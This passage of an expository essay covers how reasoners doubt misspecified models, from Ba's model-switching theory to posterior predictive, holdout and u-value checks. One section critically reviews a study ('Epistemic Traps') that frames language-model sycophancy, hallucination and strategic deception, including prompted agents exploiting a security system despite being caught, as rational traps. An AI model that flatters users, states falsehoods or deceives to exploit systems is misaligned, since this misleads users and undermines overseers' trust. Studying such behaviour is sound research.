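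The pessimist's error lasts partly because Ba assumes that agents never act to find out which model is better. Ba defends this as reasonable when the environment is complicated and switches are rare. An investor who put a little money into risky assets as a test would soon have evidence against the pessimistic model. Ordinary curiosity would not lead an investor who takes that model as given to run the test, because under the model there is certainly nothing worth finding.

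The theorem guarantees only a chance that the model survives, and survival depends on how firmly the agent initially believes in the equilibrium. Ba shows that a model can withstand every rival only if its prior gives the relevant parameter values a probability of at least 1/α. This minimum is 5% if the threshold α is 20, and 80% if it is 1.25. In a later version, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba adds that a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can be more robust than a complex correct one.

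A learner can also doubt its model too readily. In another of Ba's examples, an agent starts with the true model, under which several outcomes are equally likely, and compares it with one rival model per outcome, each treating its own outcome as almost certain. Whatever happens first, one rival will have predicted it much better than the true model did, and if the threshold for switching is low, the agent switches to that rival. The new model exaggerates the risk of a bad outcome, so the agent moves to a safer but more costly action. All the models make the same predictions about that action, so the agent never sees evidence that would bring it back to the true model. Ba's remedy is to set the threshold higher than the number of rivals.

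Averaging over the prior also helps protect a model from rivals, because it penalizes a rival that spreads its prior over many parameter values. Ba's *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025) considers an agent that instead judges each model by its best-fitting parameter value. If outcomes are continuous, every model, including the true one, can then lose to some rival.

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. Its agent fears that the true model is missing from its list and acts more cautiously when its models explain past observations badly. The fear fades when they explain them well, and the agent can cycle between caution and confidence. It would be least cautious in a self-confirming equilibrium, where its model fits the observations perfectly, so this kind of doubt would not help Ba's pessimist either.

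### Improbable events and irrelevant data

Ba's agent needs a specific rival model before it can doubt its own. Under a rule that the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed in 2012, the agent instead reconsiders its prior after a sufficiently unlikely event. The agent has a working prior and also assigns weights to other priors it might have used. If the event's probability under the working prior was above some small threshold, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, it updates the weights in light of the event and adopts whichever prior now has the most weight. Ba mentions only the case where the threshold is zero, so that the agent reconsiders only after an event it had thought impossible. No such event can occur in Ba's framework, because every model in it gives every outcome some chance.

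With a threshold above zero, whether the agent gives up its prior depends largely on how the event is described. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so an agent that looked at whole sequences would give up its prior every time. To recognize fifty heads followed by fifty tails as unusual, the agent would have to look at a feature such as the number of switches between heads and tails, and someone has to choose that feature. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the tiny probabilities of a long sequence under two models largely cancel, but it requires a second model.

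The rule also leaves open what the agent will believe next. A duty officer who saw a warning of five missiles might have considered both an attack and a serious equipment fault very unlikely. Under Ortoleva's rule, the officer would reconsider, but whether the officer then believed in an attack or a fault would depend on the officer's weights on the other priors.

All these rules assume that the agent still has the relevant data. Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein dropped that assumption in 2020. As Ba summarizes their paper, agents would realize that their model was wrong if they noticed implausible observations, but they pay attention only to data that the model treats as relevant. An error can then last even though the evidence against it is available to the agent.

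This could easily happen in the earlier examples. The coin model ignores the order of the tosses, so someone who trusts it can sensibly save memory by recording only the numbers of heads and tosses. A learner who keeps only the count and average of the clustered readings has "100 readings, average 0", which looks like excellent support for a true value of 0. No later check on the saved numbers can recover the order of the tosses or the spread of the readings.

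The learner with the summary had already seen the evidence and only had to keep it, whereas the pessimistic investor would have to do something new to get it. An AI agent that condenses its observations into working notes could make the learner's mistake if it keeps only what seems important under its current explanation.

### "Epistemic Traps" and language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory to explain three faults of language models: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence) and strategic deception. They argue that these are rational responses to a wrong model of the world, which would explain why training has not removed them. Their proofs follow from their assumptions, but those assumptions may not describe real language models.

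In one account of sycophancy, a language model can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The user approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The key assumption is that the language model has a single belief, θ, about the chance that the user will approve of agreement, and takes the chance for correction to be 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a user who usually approves of both responses.

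Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8, so honesty is approved more often. A language model that always agrees gets 60% approval, infers that correction would get only 40%, and continues to agree. One that always corrects gets 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and continues to correct. Both habits are Berk–Nash equilibria. If instead p_S is 0.3 and p_H is 0.4, the language model's current action always looks worse than the alternative, so it switches back and forth. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if and only if p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. They contrast this with an agent that is given both probabilities and is honest whenever p_H is greater than p_S.

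That comparison overstates the effect of having a wrong model. The language model that always agrees is in a self-confirming equilibrium because it correctly predicts its 60% approval and is wrong only about the action it never tries. A language model with two separate beliefs could get stuck in the same way if it initially expected 40% approval for corrections and, having no reason to experiment, never made one. Its set of possible beliefs would include the truth, so its model would not be misspecified by the paper's own definition.

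The assumption also depends on how the feedback works. Language models commonly learn from human preferences, often collected by having a person compare two answers and pick the better one. If one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the two answers' chances of winning add up to one. The assumed belief is then correct, and the trap disappears because the answer that wins more often also wins more than half the time.

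To test the theory, Xu and colleagues ran experiments on six language models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model either agreed or corrected the user. It then received a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. Its instructions were to maximize the score and to learn from the history what was rewarded, and it could see its ten most recent interactions. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the runs covered a grid of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H. The language models almost always corrected the user where only correction scored well, and almost always agreed where only agreement did. Results varied widely between runs where both scored well, and the language models switched between the two responses most often where both scored badly.

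The theory predicts this pattern, but much simpler learners would produce something similar. A learner that repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure would also mostly correct the user where only correction was rewarded, and would switch most often where correcting and agreeing both brought little reward. The experimenters recorded only actions, so the results do not show that the language models held the assumed belief. A more direct test would show a language model only the results of agreeing, then ask it to predict the approval rate for corrections. If the theory is right, the predicted rate should fall as approval for agreeing rises.

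The evidence on hallucination is weaker still. Xu and colleagues reuse the mathematics of sycophancy with the actions relabeled, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a true answer. They acknowledge that this adds no new theorem. The experiment was meant to cover both sycophancy and hallucination, but it used only the choice between agreeing with a user and correcting them.

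For deception, they prove a different result, close to Berk's. An agent can report honestly for a sure reward of 10, or exploit a security system for 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Exploiting has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. If the agent's model rules out any chance above 10%, evidence that it is always caught will raise its estimate only to 10%, and it will go on exploiting. If its model rules out any chance below 90%, it will always report honestly.

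The experiment reproduced this, but the experimenters wrote the beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that its risk was under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It exploited the system nearly every time, even when it was always caught. They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was over 90% and that safety was its highest priority, and it almost never exploited the system. These results show that language models can follow an instruction to disregard evidence, even after repeated failures, but not that they form such rigid beliefs on their own or that rigid beliefs cause the deception seen elsewhere.

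Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend designing AI systems that cannot hold the optimistic beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. In their experiment, the pessimistic agent stayed honest even when it had no chance of being caught, which is what a designer would want in a case of deception. But a system built this way could not learn that a risk was small, so if it made investments, it would behave like Ba's pessimist.

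## The dispute over whether a reasoner can doubt its whole model

Ba's agent can give up its model only for a rival it already has in mind, and Ortoleva's agent only for another prior on its list, so both depend on alternatives that someone supplied in advance. Statisticians disagree about whether a reasoner can go further and doubt everything on its list at once. Some treat this doubt as probability assigned to models not yet listed. Others think it has to come from comparing the model with data, which they regard as separate from updating. One can also leave the question open and have the reasoner learn more slowly in case its model is wrong.

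### Probability for "none of these"

On the strictest Bayesian view, doubting a model means giving some probability to another one. Bayes' rule works for whole models M₁, M₂ and so on just as it does for parameter values:

P(Mₖ | y) ∝ P(Mₖ) × p(y | Mₖ)

Here p(y | Mₖ) is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over that model's prior. Gelman and Shalizi, who oppose this view, quote the statistician Mark Schervish's argument for it. If a list contains every possibility that someone is willing to consider, rejecting the whole list would mean rejecting probability models altogether. If they are willing to consider another possibility, they should add it to the list. Doubt in this form is also easier to act on than a feeling that something is wrong. For example, an officer can weigh a 30% chance of a faulty sensor against the harm a delay could cause.

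A reasoner can try to account for possibilities that nobody has thought of by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", with a small prior probability. To update that probability, it must know how likely the data would be if none of the listed models were right, and the catch-all doesn't specify that likelihood.

The fifty heads followed by fifty tails show what happens if we make a number up. Under the coin model, with its uniform prior, that exact sequence has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. Suppose the catch-all starts at 1% and covers every way someone could have fixed the 100 results in advance, with equal weight on each. The sequence then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ under the catch-all, which raises the catch-all's own probability from 1% to about 7.5%. But any well-mixed sequence with fifty heads would have raised it by the same amount, so the suspicious order has no effect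 on the rise. Like a fair coin model, this catch-all also puts the chance of heads on toss 101 at one half, whatever came before, because equally many of the remaining sequences continue with heads and with tails.

Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate the probability of the data under a catch-all hypothesis, including that hypothesis would generally change the results substantially. Bayes' rule also never raises a probability from zero, so physicists would have needed to give relativity some prior probability before anyone had stated it.

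The best reply is to replace the catch-all, which makes no predictions, with a flexible model that does. Suppose the chance of heads depends on the previous toss, with one unknown chance after a head, another after a tail, and a uniform prior on each. Although nothing about blocks of fifty is built into this model, it gives the observed sequence a probability of about 4 in a million, roughly 4 × 10²⁵ times the probability under the coin model. Even if its prior probability had been one in a billion, the data would have made it almost certain. It also gives tails a 98% probability on toss 101.

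Nonparametric models extend this idea by allowing an unlimited number of parameters. For example, one could let the chance of heads depend on any number of earlier tosses and infer from the data how many matter. A reasoner with a rich enough model of this kind would seem to need no separate ability to doubt it, because ordinary updating would shift its probabilities towards whatever structure the data contained.

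Gelman and Shalizi sympathize with this. Given two theories of how voters choose a party, they would rather fit a larger model containing both than calculate which is more probable. But they point out that nonparametric models also make assumptions, such as certain kinds of independence, that are hard to defend except as approximations. A prior that covered every model compatible with what we know would be impossible to work with or interpret.

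They also distrust the probabilities from comparing models, because these can depend heavily on details that otherwise hardly matter. If a model has a flat prior for some quantity, widening the prior's range from 20 units to 2,000 may leave the estimate of that quantity almost unchanged. But it also divides the probability of the data under that model by about 100, which reduces the model's odds against any other model by the same factor.

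### Refutation without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi answer that the person using the model does the doubting. They compare the statistician to an employer who must supervise an agent, the Bayesian software, which is built as if one of its parameter values were exactly true. The statistician knows this assumption is false and has to check the agent's work by testing whether the fitted model would produce data like the real data. They regard this as attempted refutation, in the tradition of the philosopher Karl Popper. The check lies outside Bayesian updating and does not require a rival model.

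One of their examples comes from a study by Gelman and the political scientist Gary King of what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. The study measured partisan bias, which is how far the division of seats favoured one party compared with what the other would have won with a similar share of the vote. The usual model assumes that redistricting shifts this bias by a constant amount. If it did, a graph of later bias against earlier bias would show parallel lines for the states that redrew their districts and those that did not. The fitted lines were far from parallel. Earlier bias predicted later bias much less well in states that had redistricted, so the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, whichever party had benefited. Gelman and King thought of a model with this effect only after the graph had ruled out the usual one.

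A common objection is that one should drop a model only for a better one. If all models are false, finding a fault in one is not a discovery, and anyone who discards it without a replacement has nothing to predict with. Gelman's description of his own practice seems to support this objection. In a passage quoted in *Model checking is to Bayesian data analysis as unit testing is to software engineering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he writes that he abandons a model when a new one fits the data better or can incorporate new data.

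A model that fails a check can stay in use, with less trust in the conclusions that depend on the faulty part. The objection assumes instead that it must be dropped at once. Gelman and Shalizi check models to learn how they fail, and they accept that a false model can be reliable enough for a given purpose. Physicists knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had a replacement, and they kept using it. More recently, some fitted models of social networks produced two kinds of network, both very unlike the real one, though their average matched it on the chosen measures. Researchers could see that these models were wrong before they had better ones. *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics ...* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, describes ridiculous answers from Bayesian inference as welcome, since they show that the model needs fixing.

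A more damaging criticism concerns the test statistic, the number on which a check compares real and simulated data. In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) generated 50 data points from a curve with occasional extreme values, then fitted a straight line with normal noise. The bend was visible in a plot. To test for it, he measured how far the two end points lay above the line and the two middle points below it. About 12% of the data sets simulated from the fitted line scored at least as high as the real data, so the check did not reject the straight line at the usual 5% level. He then fitted a larger model with a term for curvature, and its estimate for that term was clearly above zero, at 0.23 with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

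Kruschke also showed the opposite error, in which a check rejects the true model. He looked for anything that seemed odd about the larger model, which had generated the data, and devised a statistic to measure what he found. Only 3.2% of simulated data sets scored as high, so the check rejected it. An analyst who is free to invent statistics can keep inventing them until one gives the desired result. Kruschke agrees that people should look for discrepancies, but he wants them to express any suspicion as an explicit addition to the model and estimate it using Bayesian methods. He suggests that even spotting a pattern in a graph may be Bayesian inference by the brain, over a large store of familiar patterns.

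His first example is less damaging than it appears, because the statistic used only four of the 50 points and a better one might well have detected the curve. The second is harder to answer. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi admit that they have no general rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter, or what to do about it. They also imagine programming an artificial intelligence to do the whole job. It could fit models, and they can "just about imagine" it expanding them from a set of basic parts. But they ask how it would judge whether real and simulated data differ in an important way without a "homunculus", a little person inside the machine, to look at them. They concede that Kruschke may be right that a program could do this using Bayesian methods.

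Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a position in between. They would check models and ask whether the results can reasonably support conclusions about the world, but keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method. Gelman and Shalizi treat a prior partly as a technical device for stabilizing estimates. They summarize the criticism as being that this makes a failed check less informative, because nobody was committed to the assumption that failed.

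Model checks have limits that no choice of statistic would remove. The statistician Christian Hennig describes several in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019). No data could rule out the hypothesis that each observation determines the next to be exactly what it turned out to be. Checking also changes which data get analyzed. If an analyst discards every data set with a suspicious extreme value, the remaining ones have fewer extreme values than the model predicts, so calculations that rely on the model are slightly off even if the model was right.

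In the coin example, both sides would start from the idea that the order of the tosses might matter. One would count the switches between heads and tails, and the other would add a model in which each toss depends on the last. The count would also expose a sequence with too many switches, and it requires no view of what causes them. Only the added model gives a new forecast for toss 101. The idea that order might matter did not come from the original model's posterior in either case, so a machine would need some other source for it.

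### Learning more slowly

A reasoner can also protect itself a little without any such idea. In a tempered posterior, the likelihood has an exponent η (the Greek letter eta) between 0 and 1:

p(θ | y, η) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the reasoner never learns anything. At η = 0.5, the 100 coin tosses count as 50, and the posterior's standard deviation rises from 0.049 to 0.069. For the instrument whose readings fell into two clusters, η = 0.04 would raise the posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5, which is how much the average of 100 readings actually varies. In both cases the posterior's centre stays the same, so the coin still looks fair and the instrument still seems to be measuring something near 0.

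Tempering can do more than widen an estimate. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) presents a regression problem in which ordinary updating fails badly. Each data point depends on a simulated coin toss. On heads, x falls anywhere between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around 0. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The best prediction of y is therefore 0 at every x. The learner can choose among polynomials with up to 50 terms in x, including the correct one, the flat line at 0. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise is equally strong at every x.

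After 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), the ordinary posterior favoured complicated curves that strayed from zero, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right curve and should have been harmless. In a similar experiment with 50 separate input variables, the squared prediction error was about three times the best achievable until the learner had seen about 100 points. The learner then recovered, but this took much longer with 100 variables. When the noise was constant, ordinary updating worked very well with either 50 or 100 variables.

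Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the way Bayesian prediction averages over many curves. Each curve has one noise level for all x, so no single curve can predict that y will be almost exactly 0 at x = 0 and much more variable elsewhere. A mixture of wandering curves that all pass close to (0, 0) can come closer to this, because the curves spread out elsewhere. The mixture gives the observed data a higher probability than the flat line does, so updating favours it. But the average of those curves predicts y poorly.

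Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for η. For each one, it goes through the data in order, predicts each new point from a single curve drawn at random from the tempered posterior, and averages the loss over the possible draws. It then chooses the η with the smallest total loss. Scoring curves singly removes the advantage that a mixture gains from disagreement among its curves. In the polynomial problem, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right.

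The obvious Bayesian alternative is to choose the η that makes the data most probable under the model's own predictions. This tended to leave η near 1 and did not improve the predictions. The failure supports Gelman and Shalizi's claim that a model is a poor test of its own adequacy. But it does not refute the strict Bayesian view, because adding a model with varying noise would have removed the cause of the poor predictions.

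SafeBayes also detects some errors. It chooses an η well below 1 only if the posterior keeps spreading its weight over curves that make different predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen show that, under certain conditions, a reasoner who believed the model would expect this spreading to stop quickly. A small η is therefore a sign that the model may be wrong, as well as a precaution. It does not show which assumption is at fault, whereas a plot of the data would have shown that half the points were in one place.

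It is unclear how often real data cause this kind of trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own example "evilly chosen" and say the question needs more study. In *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, they add that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle every problem a wrong model causes.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

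Very confident conclusions call for a simpler kind of doubt, which needs neither a rival model nor a test statistic. The missile officer who was 99% sure of the stated false-alarm rate was already using it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

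A safety report provides only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if there were one. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Halving the risk inside the argument would make practically no difference.

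The assumed rate of flaws may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers don't warrant retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though patients' lives may depend on it. To make the estimate less crude, Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. At Thule, the model failed. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

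Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, popularized the same idea in a 2010 essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election forecast that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it should be much lower, because people who build election forecasts make serious mistakes more often than once in a billion attempts.

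The formula has the same catch-all problem, since P(X | not A) is the risk if the argument is wrong in some unspecified way. But a rough guess may be enough for a single event. If the risk given a flaw were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would still be about a hundred times the report's figure. Updating on the coin tosses requires more than a rough guess, because the catch-all would need a probability for every possible sequence.

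This reasoning may seem to justify doubting everything, since any argument might contain a flaw, and so might any argument that it doesn't. Ord and colleagues accept that the doubt never disappears, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. As with the 29 checks on Soviet missile warnings, the gain disappears if both arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption.

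Doubting the whole model also makes little difference to most decisions. It might change an ordinary probability, such as 10%, by a thousandth of a percentage point. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same increase in the risk of a house fire does not.

Doubting a model also does not support every improbable claim equally. Suppose a lottery ticket's stated odds of winning are 1 in 100 million. A mistake in those odds would be no reason to expect this ticket to win rather than any other, so P(X | not A), the chance that it wins if the stated odds are wrong, stays close to 1 in 100 million and the doubt changes almost nothing. Doubt matters more with a warning system, because a fault in the system is a likely cause of the kind of alarm on the screen.

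The rate at which past arguments turned out to be flawed applies equally to sound and unsound arguments. It can show that someone who states odds of one in a billion is overconfident, but finding out which arguments are flawed requires looking for signs of error in each one.

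## Statistical checks of a fitted model

With a statistical model, looking for signs of error is partly a mechanical job, because anyone who has fitted the model can use it to generate imaginary data. If the real data look very different, something is wrong. Whatever the philosophical objections to such a model check, statisticians use it routinely. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the real data, y, to get a posterior for its parameters.
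2. Draw a parameter value from the posterior and simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. Repeat this many times, with a new parameter value each time.
3. Compute a test statistic, T, on every simulated data set and on the real one.
4. See where the real value falls among the simulated values.

The usual summary is a p-value, the share of simulated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

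p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

Here y_rep is a simulated data set, which comes from the predictive distribution

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

A p-value very close to 0 or 1 means that the model would rarely produce data with a value of T as extreme as the real data's.

These steps describe a posterior predictive check. A prior predictive check skips the fitting and draws the parameter values from the prior, p(θ), so it tests what the model predicted before anyone saw the data. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) credits Box with introducing the prior version in 1980. Donald Rubin replaced the prior with the posterior in 1984, as Irwin Guttman had proposed in 1967. In 1996, Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern let the statistic depend on the parameters as well as the data, so a check can use, for example, the average squared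 distance between the data and what a given θ predicts.

### Heads and switches

The coin that landed heads fifty times and then tails fifty times shows how much the result of a check depends on the statistic. The table gives the results for the number of heads and the number of switches between heads and tails, under the coin model with its uniform prior.

| | Heads | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 50 | 1 |
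| Average in posterior simulations | 50 | 49 |
| Chance of a result this extreme, posterior | 0.53 (50 or more) | below 10⁻¹⁸ (1 or fewer) |
| Average in prior simulations | 50 | 33 |
| Chance of a result this extreme, prior | 0.50 (50 or more) | 0.02 (1 or fewer) |

The model fits the number of heads about as well as possible. However, even a million posterior simulations would almost certainly include none that came close to the real number of switches between heads and tails.

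The prior check on switches is much weaker. A uniform prior allows coins that nearly always land on the same side, so about 2% of its simulated data sets are all heads or all tails and have no switches. The posterior rules out such coins as an explanation for the lack of switches, because half the real tosses were heads.

The number of heads was a poor choice of statistic because the model uses it to set θ. If 90 of the 100 tosses had been heads, the posterior would have moved to match, and the simulated data sets would have averaged about 89 heads. The average is a poor choice for the same reason in the case of the instrument whose readings fell at −5 and +5. The fitted model reproduces their average of 0, but its simulated readings have a standard deviation of about 1, while the real ones have a standard deviation of 5. A check can detect only faults that affect its statistic, and a person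 or, in some recent work, a language model has to choose that statistic.

### Using the data twice

A p-value is easiest to interpret if it is calibrated, which means that when the model is right, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An analyst who rejects models with p-values below 0.05 will then reject a correct model 5% of the time. The p-values from posterior predictive checks generally aren't calibrated. These checks use the same data to fit the model and to test it, so the simulated data sets resemble the real one partly because the model was fitted to it. The p-values tend to bunch around 0.5, and wrong models pass too often.

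Moran and colleagues give an extreme case. An analyst assumes that the data follow a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, and uses the sample average as the test statistic. The data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average does not converge, however many observations there are. The posterior for the mean centres almost exactly on the sample average, so about half the simulated averages are above the observed one. With enough data, the p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. The largest observation would have been a better statistic, but the analyst would have to think of using it.

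Some statisticians have tried to repair the p-value by running the same check on many data sets simulated from the model and seeing how unusual the real p-value is among the results. Moran and colleagues show that this calibrates the p-values but doesn't make the check any better at finding faults. In the Cauchy example, the adjusted p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whether the data are normal or Cauchy, because the original p-value contained no information that could distinguish the two.

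### Holding back some of the data

The obvious alternative is to test the model on data that played no part in the fit. In a holdout predictive check, the analyst divides the data into y_obs and y_new, fits the model to the first part and computes

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

where y_rep now comes from the model fitted to y_obs alone. Moran and colleagues prove that for a broad class of statistics, this p-value is calibrated in large samples. It also rescues the sample average in the Cauchy example. Under the normal model, the averages of two halves of the data should move closer together as the data grow. With Cauchy data they don't, so the chance that the check rejects the model approaches 100%.

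Their simulated test was a regression with 50 data points and 100 coefficients. Five coefficients were 3.5 and the rest were random draws centred on zero. The form of the model was correct, but the experimenters varied the width of the prior on the coefficients. With a very wide prior, the model fits the noise in the 50 points and predicts new points badly. The test statistic was the average squared error, scaled by the noise level assumed in the model. Over 100 repetitions at each width, the posterior check's p-values stayed close to 0.5, so it never detected the overfitting. The adjusted versions also failed to reject the model. The holdout p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 when the prior was narrow, as they should be, and clustered near 0 when it was wide. A prior predictive check also rejected the wide priors, but only at greater widths than the holdout check did.

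Splitting the data between fitting and testing leaves less for each, and the result depends on how the analyst splits it. In the coin example, if the analyst fits the model to the first fifty tosses, which are all heads, the model gives the remaining fifty tails a chance of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, so even the number of heads is enough to reveal the fault. But if the analyst fits the model to every other toss, both parts contain 25 heads and 25 tails, and the number of heads no longer reveals it.

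For data collected over time, *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) suggests holding back the end of the series if the model will have to predict far ahead, and pieces throughout the series if it only has to describe the period or predict the near future.

The "split predictive check" is the same holdout method, developed independently. One simulation showed a limit to what it can detect. A Poisson distribution was fitted to counts with an average of 2 but a variance 201 times what a Poisson distribution allows, and the statistic was again the average. The held-out average usually fell far outside the range the model predicted, but it sometimes landed inside by chance. The check therefore detected the fault only about 90% of the time, and this rate did not improve as the sample grew to 5,000. The ordinary posterior check almost never detected the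 fault.

To fix this, they divide the data into many groups, run a separate split check on each, and test whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 5,000 observations, they would use about 65 groups of 77. In large samples, this "divided" check detected the excess variance almost every time. It also worked when the counts varied too little, which a single split check misses because the held-out average is then closer to the prediction than it should be and no single p-value looks alarming. The only fault it missed was a variance 10% below the Poisson value.

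The divided check needs plenty of data, and its reliability depends on how the data are divided. When Li and Huggins used only 10% of each group for fitting, or as much as 90%, the check rejected correct models too often even with 5,000 observations. They recommend splitting each group in half. Using too many groups also led to too many rejections of correct models. With a better statistic, there would have been much less need for the divided check. The posterior check detected the excess variance well once they replaced the average count with the average of the squared or cubed counts.

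### Turning the model into uniform random numbers

In *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, Covington and Miller (2025) try to check models without requiring the analyst to invent a statistic for each one. Suppose someone draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and then draws a second value from the posterior given those data. Given the data, both values have the same distribution, so over many repetitions the second also follows the prior. If a posterior draw based on real data would be very surprising as a draw from the prior, some part of the model is wrong.

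The method rewrites every random quantity in the model, including the data, as a function of a random number between 0 and 1, which Covington and Miller call a u-value. For the coin with a uniform prior, the first u-value is θ. Each toss has its own u-value, and the coin lands heads if that number is at least 1 − θ.

To check the model, the analyst draws θ from the posterior, then draws a random number for each real toss, between 1 − θ and 1 for a head and between 0 and 1 − θ for a tail. If the model is right, these numbers together should look like independent draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds exactly, even for small data sets and even though the same data were used to fit the model. The analyst can use standard tests to look for extreme values, uneven spread, and dependence among the numbers or on an outside variable such as time. The analyst repeats the tests over many posterior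 draws and combines the p-values with a method that accounts for the draws sharing one data set.

Covington and Miller tried this on 100 simulated coin tosses. Each toss had an 80% chance of copying the one before and was otherwise a fresh toss of a fair coin. The test for uneven spread gave a p-value of 0.74, which is reasonable because nothing was wrong with the overall proportion of heads. The test for dependence between neighbouring tosses gave a p-value of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. Fifty heads followed by fifty tails should also fail the second test, because neighbouring u-values would nearly all be high in the first half and low in the second.

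A standard example is a set of 66 measurements that the astronomer Simon Newcomb made in 1882 to find the speed of light. Two are far below the others. A posterior check that uses the smallest measurement easily shows that a normal distribution doesn't fit, but Covington and Miller point out that whoever chose that statistic had apparently looked at the data first. Their test for uneven spread, which doesn't require looking at the data first, gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. On data simulated from a normal distribution, it gave 0.98.

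The method is convenient, but someone still had to decide to compare each toss with the next one, and that test could miss a dependence between tosses fifty places apart. The results can also point to the wrong part of the model. When Covington and Miller gave the Newcomb model a confident prior based on Léon Foucault's less accurate measurement of 1862, the model failed every test, even on simulated data that were normally distributed. The form of the distribution was right for those data, but the prior had pulled the fit so far off that the data's u-values were uneven too.

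A larger simulation used 100,000 data sets of 500 points for each kind of fault. In the fitted model, each value in a series depended on the previous one. When the noise grew over time, the test for dependence on time reacted strongly and the others hardly reacted. When each value actually depended on the previous two, all the tests reacted to some extent, but the one that compared values two steps apart reacted most. The strongest reaction was usually a good guide to the fault.

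### Comparing the posterior with a second one

One can also look for a wrong model by fitting it in two ways and seeing whether the results agree. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, compare the standard posterior with one designed to predict well. Both come from choosing a distribution Q over the parameters to minimize a total cost. For the standard posterior, the cost is

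−Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + D(Q ‖ prior)

and for the prediction-oriented one it is

−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + D(Q ‖ prior)

The second term in both is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. They differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The standard posterior scores each parameter value separately, so with enough data it concentrates on the least wrong one. The prediction-oriented version scores the blended prediction of all the parameter values. If the model is wrong, a blend may predict better than any single value, in which case Q stays spread out no matter how much data there is.

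For the readings at −5 and +5, the standard posterior is a narrow peak at 0, whereas a prediction-oriented posterior with a reasonably wide prior would put about half its weight near −5 and half near +5. The two posteriors would predict very different readings, and the method checks for this difference as a sign that the model is wrong.

The method would miss the fault in the coin model. A blend of coins with different biases predicts a single toss no better than one coin with their average bias, so both posteriors give heads a chance of one half, whatever the order of the tosses. The method assumes that observations are independent once the parameters are known, and the coin violates that assumption.

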